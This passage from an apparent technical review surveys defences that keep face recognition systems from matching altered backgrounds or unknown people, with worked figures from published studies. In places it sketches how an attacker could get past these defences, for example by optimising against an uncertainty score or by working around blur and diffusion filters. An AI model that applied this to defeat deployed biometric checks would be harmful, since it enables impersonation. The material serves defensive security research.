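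A system can also combine the two scores. One entry in the 2017 competition that Günther and colleagues organised divided the detector's confidence by the distance between the embeddings. If a clear face and a patch of leaves are both 0.5 from someone's template, and the detector gives them confidences of 0.98 and 0.30, the face scores 1.96 and the leaves 0.60. This entry rejected almost all of its false detections, even at low thresholds. At its loosest setting it named 71% of the enrolled people's faces correctly, compared with 89% for the entry that eventually gave every false detection a name. The two entries used different networks, so the weighting may not explain the gap. An attacker would have to raise both the detector's confidence and the similarity, as the combined attack on eyeglass frames already did for faces.

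Dermalog's check for hidden landmarks had a similar trade-off. At their loosest settings, its two entries made 0.81 and 0.85 false identifications per image, compared with 1.45 for the AdaFace entry, but they correctly named only 79% of the enrolled people's faces.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

In Random Temperature Scaling, Shang and colleagues get their uncertainty score by adding a second output to the face network. This output sets a number t, called the temperature. During training, the software divides the raw score for each person by t before converting the scores to probabilities.

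Suppose the raw scores for three people are 5, 1 and 0. At a temperature of t = 1, the first person gets a probability of 97.6%, and at t = 5 only 55%. The higher temperature raises the training loss from 0.02 to 0.60 if the image shows the first person, but lowers it from 4.0 to 1.4 if the image shows the second. The network therefore learns to give a high temperature to images it tends to get wrong. The actual method draws t at random around a scale the network predicts, and a penalty keeps this scale close to 1. After training, the scale serves as the uncertainty score.

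This training needs no examples of non-faces. On the 4,020 pictures of cats and dogs that had fooled a face detector, the score did better than the length of the embedding in MagFace and AdaFace:

| Score | Animals rejected when 90% of faces pass | Animals rejected when 95% of faces pass | Animal pictures that still pass at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding length, MagFace | 79.7% | 63.9% | about 1,450 |
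| Embedding length, AdaFace | 87.3% | 84.0% | about 640 |
| Random Temperature Scaling | 99.6% | 98.1% | about 75 |

This is the best result for any defence on non-face images in the studies covered here. The extra output didn't reduce the network's accuracy, which averaged 97.12% over seven benchmarks, the same as an ordinary ArcFace network. The system does turn away 5% of real faces, probably including many in profile, which also received high uncertainty. Another uncertainty method in the same comparison, which treats each embedding as a cloud of possible points, rejected only 31% of the animals at the 95% setting.

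The pictures were all of animals and nobody had altered them. Foliage or brickwork might be easier to reject because it has no eyes, but this needs testing. An attacker with the network's weights could also compute the gradient of the uncertainty score and look for the change δ that maximises

cosine similarity to the target - β × uncertainty of x + δ

where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. The test didn't include such an attack.

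Embedding length may be even easier to imitate. The LOTS algorithm moves an image's unscaled features towards the target's, so it brings their length closer as well as their direction. If it succeeded on a photograph of a hedge, the altered image would probably pass a length test too.

Operators could use the same scores to check photographs when they enrol people. This check wouldn't stop an attack on a good template, but it could remove the blank and blurred templates that accidental matches may depend on. It would need to run only once per photograph.

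### Rejecting people who are not enrolled

The usual way to reject people who are not enrolled is to set a single similarity threshold. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther and Cruz, 2017) found that the extreme value machine rejected unknown people better. This method measures how close each enrolled person's photographs are to those of other people, then estimates the probability that a probe at a given distance belongs to that person. It therefore accepts a narrower range of probes for someone who has close lookalikes in the gallery.

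The other entry in the 2017 competition that rejected almost all untouched background used this method. At its loosest setting, it correctly named 54% of the enrolled people's faces, the lowest share of the three main entries.

Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, used a person's other enrolled photographs to check the best match. If the probe shows that person, their other photographs should also rank near the top of the search, for example at 2, 3 and 5. A stranger may match one photograph because of a similar expression, beard or lighting, but the person's other photographs should then rank much lower, for example at 40, 300 and 1,200. A small neural network uses three such ranks to predict whether the person in the probe is in the gallery.

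In half of the test searches, the researchers removed the person being searched for from the gallery. With AdaFace embeddings of African-American men, the new method was right in 97.7% of searches, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary threshold. With blurred probes, the figures were 97.4% and 72.5%.

The comparison makes the threshold look worse than it is. Bhatta and colleagues set it to accept only one outsider in 10,000. If it met that target, it recognised only about 43% of enrolled people, and nearly all of its errors were failures to recognise them. The new method was wrong in 2.3% of searches. If these errors were split evenly between outsiders and enrolled people, it accepted about 2.3% of outsiders, more than 200 times the threshold's target rate. A looser threshold might have closed much of the gap.

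The method needs several photographs of each person, four in the main experiments. It also depends on a good recognition network. With FaceNet and low-resolution probes, its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The method was tested only with face probes, but it should also help with some accidental matches on backgrounds. If a wall matches someone only because one of their templates is a blank crop, that person's other photographs should rank far down the list of matches. A deliberate attack is harder to catch, because the ranks depend only on the probe's embedding and the gallery.

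### The limit of tests that use only the embedding

If a wall and a photograph of a person have exactly the same embedding, a test that uses only the embedding must accept both or reject both. In practice the two embeddings differ slightly, and geometry shows how close they have to be.

Take the recognizability score from *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, which is 1 minus the cosine between an embedding and the centre of the unrecognizable cluster, with a cut-off of 0.60. Suppose an attacker alters a wall until its cosine with a target is 0.97, and the target's cosine with the cluster's centre is 0.1. The wall is then 14.1 degrees from the target, and the target is 84.3 degrees from the centre. The wall must therefore be at least 84.3 - 14.1 = 70.2 degrees from the centre. In cosines, with a for the wall and target and b for the target and centre, this is

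cosine of wall and centre ≤ ab + √(1 - a²) × √(1 - b²) = 0.097 + 0.242 = 0.339

The wall's recognizability score is at least 1 - 0.339, or about 0.66, so the system accepts it. The system also accepts any image whose match with this target is about 0.952 or more.

At the ArcFace threshold of 0.36 there is no such guarantee. The embedding of a wall that only just matches is 68.9 degrees from the target and could be as little as 15.4 degrees from the centre, which gives a score of only 0.04. This would happen if the wall's embedding started at the centre and moved straight towards the target, stopping at the first match.

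An attacker who knows about the test can keep perturbing the image until it passes the cut-off, which requires the embedding to end up at least 66.4 degrees from the centre instead of 15.4. This makes the attack harder when the wall's embedding starts in the cluster, and the larger movement may require a more visible change, though researchers don't seem to have measured how much more visible. A wall whose embedding starts elsewhere may pass without extra effort, since two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

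Bhatta and colleagues' method has the same limit. If another photograph of the target has a cosine of 0.7 with the template the attacker copied, an altered wall with a cosine of 0.97 to that template has a cosine of at least 0.50 with the other photograph. Few strangers' photographs would score higher, so the ranks would look like those of a genuine match. The attacker could improve the ranks by aiming at the average of several photographs of the target.

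Chai and colleagues also use distance from the cluster's centre to rate image quality, so the same argument applies to their score. An attacker who copies a clear face's embedding closely enough also copies its score, however well that score picks out blurred faces. The argument doesn't establish that attackers can reach 0.97 from a photograph of a wall, which also still needs to be measured.

### Tests that use the picture

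A test can avoid this limit by using information that the final embedding discards. The temperature output does this because it comes from an earlier part of the network, and a second face detector does it because it works on the pixels. An attacker can still try to pass both the extra test and the match. The set of crops with a particular embedding has about 37,121 dimensions, and fixing one more score typically removes only one of them. But the extra test could help a great deal if passing it requires a visible change.

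The distance from face space, which Turk and Pentland used in 1991, can guarantee this in some cases. Because it is a straight-line distance, changing a picture by some amount can't reduce it by more than that amount. For a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a change of at most 4 levels out of 255 in each value has a total length of at most

4/255 × √37,632 = 3.04

If a wall typically differs from its reconstruction by 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, its distance from face space is about 19.4. The attacker can reduce this to 16.4 at best, so a system that rejects everything beyond 10 will reject the wall whatever recognition network it uses. To get the wall accepted, the attacker would have to change pixel values by typically at least 12 levels each.

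These numbers are only an illustration, and a limit this strict may reject some real faces. Turk and Pentland worked with a small set of faces photographed under controlled conditions. Faces seen from the side or in harsh light can also lie far from face space, and a smooth wall may lie closer than dense foliage. The guarantee only covers changes up to a certain size, so it doesn't apply to an image synthesised from noise with no bound on the change.

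A second face detector offers no simple guarantee of protection, but it could force the attacker to fool two networks at once. It should have a different design from the first, though this may not be enough, because patches computed against one face detector have caused false detections in others.

Liveness checks test whether a living person is in front of the camera, using cues such as depth, movement or the way skin reflects light. A pattern printed on a flat wall should fail a depth check. The check may not help if the attacker bypasses the camera by uploading a file or feeding pixels directly into the software. Many surveillance cameras also can't measure depth or prompt a passer-by to turn their head. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, list fake objects shown to the sensor and adversarial perturbations as separate open security questions. There seem to be no published error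 rates for liveness checks on altered backgrounds.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the recognition network itself. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change δ to each training image x with the correct answer y:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Deb and colleagues trained one FaceNet network normally and another on images perturbed by up to 8 levels out of 256. On unaltered photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the first network was 99.13% accurate and the second 98.27%, so the second made about twice as many errors.

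The loss of accuracy was greater when the researchers tested ArcFace at a false match rate of 0.1%. ArcFace matched 99.82% of unaltered pairs of the same person without a defence and 96.42% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also reduced the share of pairs it matched from 34.27% to 11.23% when someone had altered a photograph to hide the person's identity, although the defence was meant to improve matching in these cases. ArcFace did little better with three related training methods, matching between 13.89% and 17.97% of these pairs. The researchers attribute both declines to the effect of adversarial training on ArcFace's feature space.

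These results from 2020 concern altered faces that should match but don't. They do not measure resistance to impersonation, and a network that matches fewer pairs of every kind could even have fewer false matches. Adversarial training might also protect backgrounds by forcing an attacker to make larger changes, as the experiments on object networks suggest. To find out, researchers would have to include altered non-face images in the training or at least in the test.

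*NADD* (2026), a paper on filtering perturbations, still describes adversarial training as weak against kinds of attack the network did not train on. Adversarial training also takes much longer than ordinary training, because the software has to keep computing new attacks as the network trains. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, training on small perturbations hardly helped FaceNet resist large changes to faces.

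### Training on unknown people

Another way to change the network is to train it on pictures that belong to none of the people on its list. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Unknown Identity Rejection Loss*, added a second loss for such pictures:

loss = -(log p_1 + log p_2 + ... + log p_n)

where p_1 to p_n are the probabilities that the network gives to the n people in the training set. The loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With three people, equal probabilities give a loss of 3.3, while probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give 6.1.

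Yu and colleagues collected over 4.9 million unlabelled faces from the web and removed those that probably showed someone already in the training set. They then continued training ordinary ArcFace networks on batches of three-quarters labelled and one-quarter unlabelled images.

On 10,000 new faces of unknown people, the average probability of the top match fell from 54.5% to 51.4% for the largest network, and by between about half a percentage point and just over one point for the other three. The largest network still gave one person a probability above 90% for 12.5% of the faces, down from 14.7%.

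The effect may have been so small partly because the training only weakly favoured equal probabilities. To avoid numerical problems, Yu and colleagues applied the softmax formula a second time, to the probabilities themselves. With tens of thousands of people, the loss for a completely certain identification is then only about 0.72 higher than for perfectly equal probabilities. They also multiplied this loss by 0.1 before adding it to the main one.

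Accuracy did not fall. At a false match rate of one in a million, the largest network accepted 91.5% of true pairs, up from 89.7%. The gain almost disappeared at looser thresholds.

The loss doesn't require a name for each picture, so developers could apply it to pictures of walls and foliage as easily as to strangers' faces, though the published experiments used only faces. It also doesn't ensure low cosine similarity with people who enrol later, because it equalises probabilities only across people in the training set. An attacker who obtained the retrained network could compute new perturbations against it.

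The watchlist competition gives some indirect evidence on backgrounds. One entry passed AdaFace embeddings through an extra network trained on the enrolled people and 1,600 unknown people. This raised the share of enrolled faces that the system named correctly from 11.1% to 12.0% when one false identification was allowed per 1,000 images, but lowered it from 92.1% to 88.6% when one was allowed per image. The extra network received only embeddings, so it could not distinguish a wall from a face with the same embedding.

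### Guarantees for small changes

Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the network's most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise and the network gives that answer for at least a share p of noisy copies, the answer can't change within a distance of

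radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 97.7%, for example, gives a radius of 2σ.

In *Adversarial Image Translation*, Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019) applied this method to two networks that each identified ten people, using 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same answer, this establishes with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.3%, which limits the radius to about 2.46σ. Their strongest noise had a σ of 255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so the maximum radius was about 628, which matches their report that every radius was below 630.

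A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 628, spread evenly, allows a change of only 1.6 levels per value. A perturbation of 4 levels per value has a length of 1,552, well outside the guarantee. Using more noisy copies would raise the radius slowly and take longer to process. Stronger noise could also raise it, but makes a face harder to recognise.

Kakizaki and Yoshida altered faces much more visibly, by changing hair colour or adding makeup or eyeglasses. About 90% of their attacks on the undefended networks succeeded, and people judged the original and altered pictures to show the same person 76.6% of the time. They report that every altered image lay beyond the certified radii. However, their average distances for makeup and eyeglasses, about 461 million and 3.6 million, exceed the maximum possible distance between two pictures of this size, about 99,000.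 These figures may be squared distances, in which case the changes for makeup and eyeglasses would still be larger than 628, but the average for hair colour would be only about 121, which a certificate might cover.

The certified defence's certificate covers only pictures within a certain distance of a given picture, so large changes can fool the network without breaking it. The certificate also doesn't protect against images synthesised from noise, because they have no nearby original with a correct answer to preserve. If the network identifies a synthesised image as "Ana" in almost every noisy copy, the certificate even guarantees that all images within a certain distance of it will also be identified as Ana.

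For a real wall, a certificate helps only if the system correctly rejects the unaltered wall. An attacker then has to make a change larger than the certified radius to cause a false match. If the unaltered wall already matches someone, the certificate only guarantees that changes within the radius won't correct the error.

### Detecting and removing perturbations

A system can check each picture for tampering and try to remove it, without changing the recognition network. FaceGuard, which Deb and colleagues introduced in 2020, does both with networks that are trained together. A generator adds varied perturbations to faces, a detector learns to distinguish the altered faces from the originals, and a purifier learns to estimate the perturbation and subtract it.

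FaceGuard's detector was right 99.81% of the time on six kinds of attack it had not trained on. It wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 unaltered faces and missed 46 of 54,984 altered ones. The purifier raised the share of attacked pairs that ArcFace matched from 34.27% to 77.46%. The share for unaltered pairs fell only from 99.82% to 99.81%, so FaceGuard avoided most of the accuracy loss on unaltered faces that adversarial training causes.

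All the inputs in FaceGuard's tests were faces altered to hide someone's identity. The attacks were designed to fool the face recognition model ArcFace, but not FaceGuard's detector. FaceGuard might also give unpredictable results on an image of a wall, because its detector was trained only to separate unaltered faces from altered ones.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with separate tests for detecting altered faces and for recognising people despite the alterations. The final test used four kinds of attack, three of them new to the entrants. The winning detector missed 0.19% of altered faces and wrongly flagged 3.47% of unaltered ones. Another entry wrongly flagged only 0.43% of unaltered faces but missed 8.73% of altered ones. At an airport with 10,000 honest travellers a day, the winning detector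 would stop about 347 of them and the other about 43.

The winning detector learned to recognise each of ten kinds of attack separately and then added up the ten scores. All the detectors were worse at detecting a grid of black lines over the face, which is made without calculating gradients. For the entry with few false alarms, the measure of separation fell to 77 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

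In the recognition test, one team blurred each picture slightly before passing it to FaceNet. Another used a network that restores damaged photographs, and a third used adversarial training. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate.

| Measure | Blur | Restoration network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
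| Equal error rate on unaltered faces | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Successful impersonation, changes in local patches | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Successful impersonation, changes designed to survive rescaling | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| Successful hiding, grid of black lines | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Successful hiding, changes to the most significant bits of pixel values | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |

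Blurring did best overall, but the results don't show how much of this was due to the blur, because the teams used different recognition networks and there is no result for the same FaceNet without blurring. The adversarially trained network performed poorly even on unaltered faces, which the organisers suggest may be due to how the team implemented it. If the organisers measured impersonation at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal, that system would have matched about 39% of strangers without any attack.

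The attacker in this competition was also fairly weak. The organisers computed the gradient-based attacks on an ArcFace network without using the entrants' systems, so the attacks had to transfer to them. Impersonation often transfers poorly between networks, so some of the attacks might have failed without any defence. An attacker who knew about the blur could include it in the optimisation, as with alignment, so that the search favours smoother changes that remain after blurring.

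More recent filters use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. A method called DiffPure adds some noise to the input and then uses such a model to remove it. With a setting a between 0 and 1, the noisy picture is

√a × picture + √(1 - a) × random noise

If pixel values run from -1 to 1 and a is 0.9, the noise has a typical size of 0.32, while a perturbation of 4 levels out of 255 has a size of 0.03. The noise can hide much of the perturbation, and the model then rebuilds a plausible picture from what remains. This takes a series of extra calculations for each image and loses some real detail.

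*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences that use diffusion models, reports that adaptive attacks can break this denoising defence. The attacker computes the gradient through every denoising step, working in segments to save memory. *NADD* adds that attackers can also fool the classifier that some filters use to guide the denoising. These findings concern image networks in general, not face recognition.

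For a background, the result may depend on what the diffusion model was trained on. If it learned from many kinds of scenes, it might turn an altered hedge back into an ordinary one, which would rarely match anyone. But it might add facial features to the hedge as it removes the noise if it learned only from faces, and this could make a match more likely.
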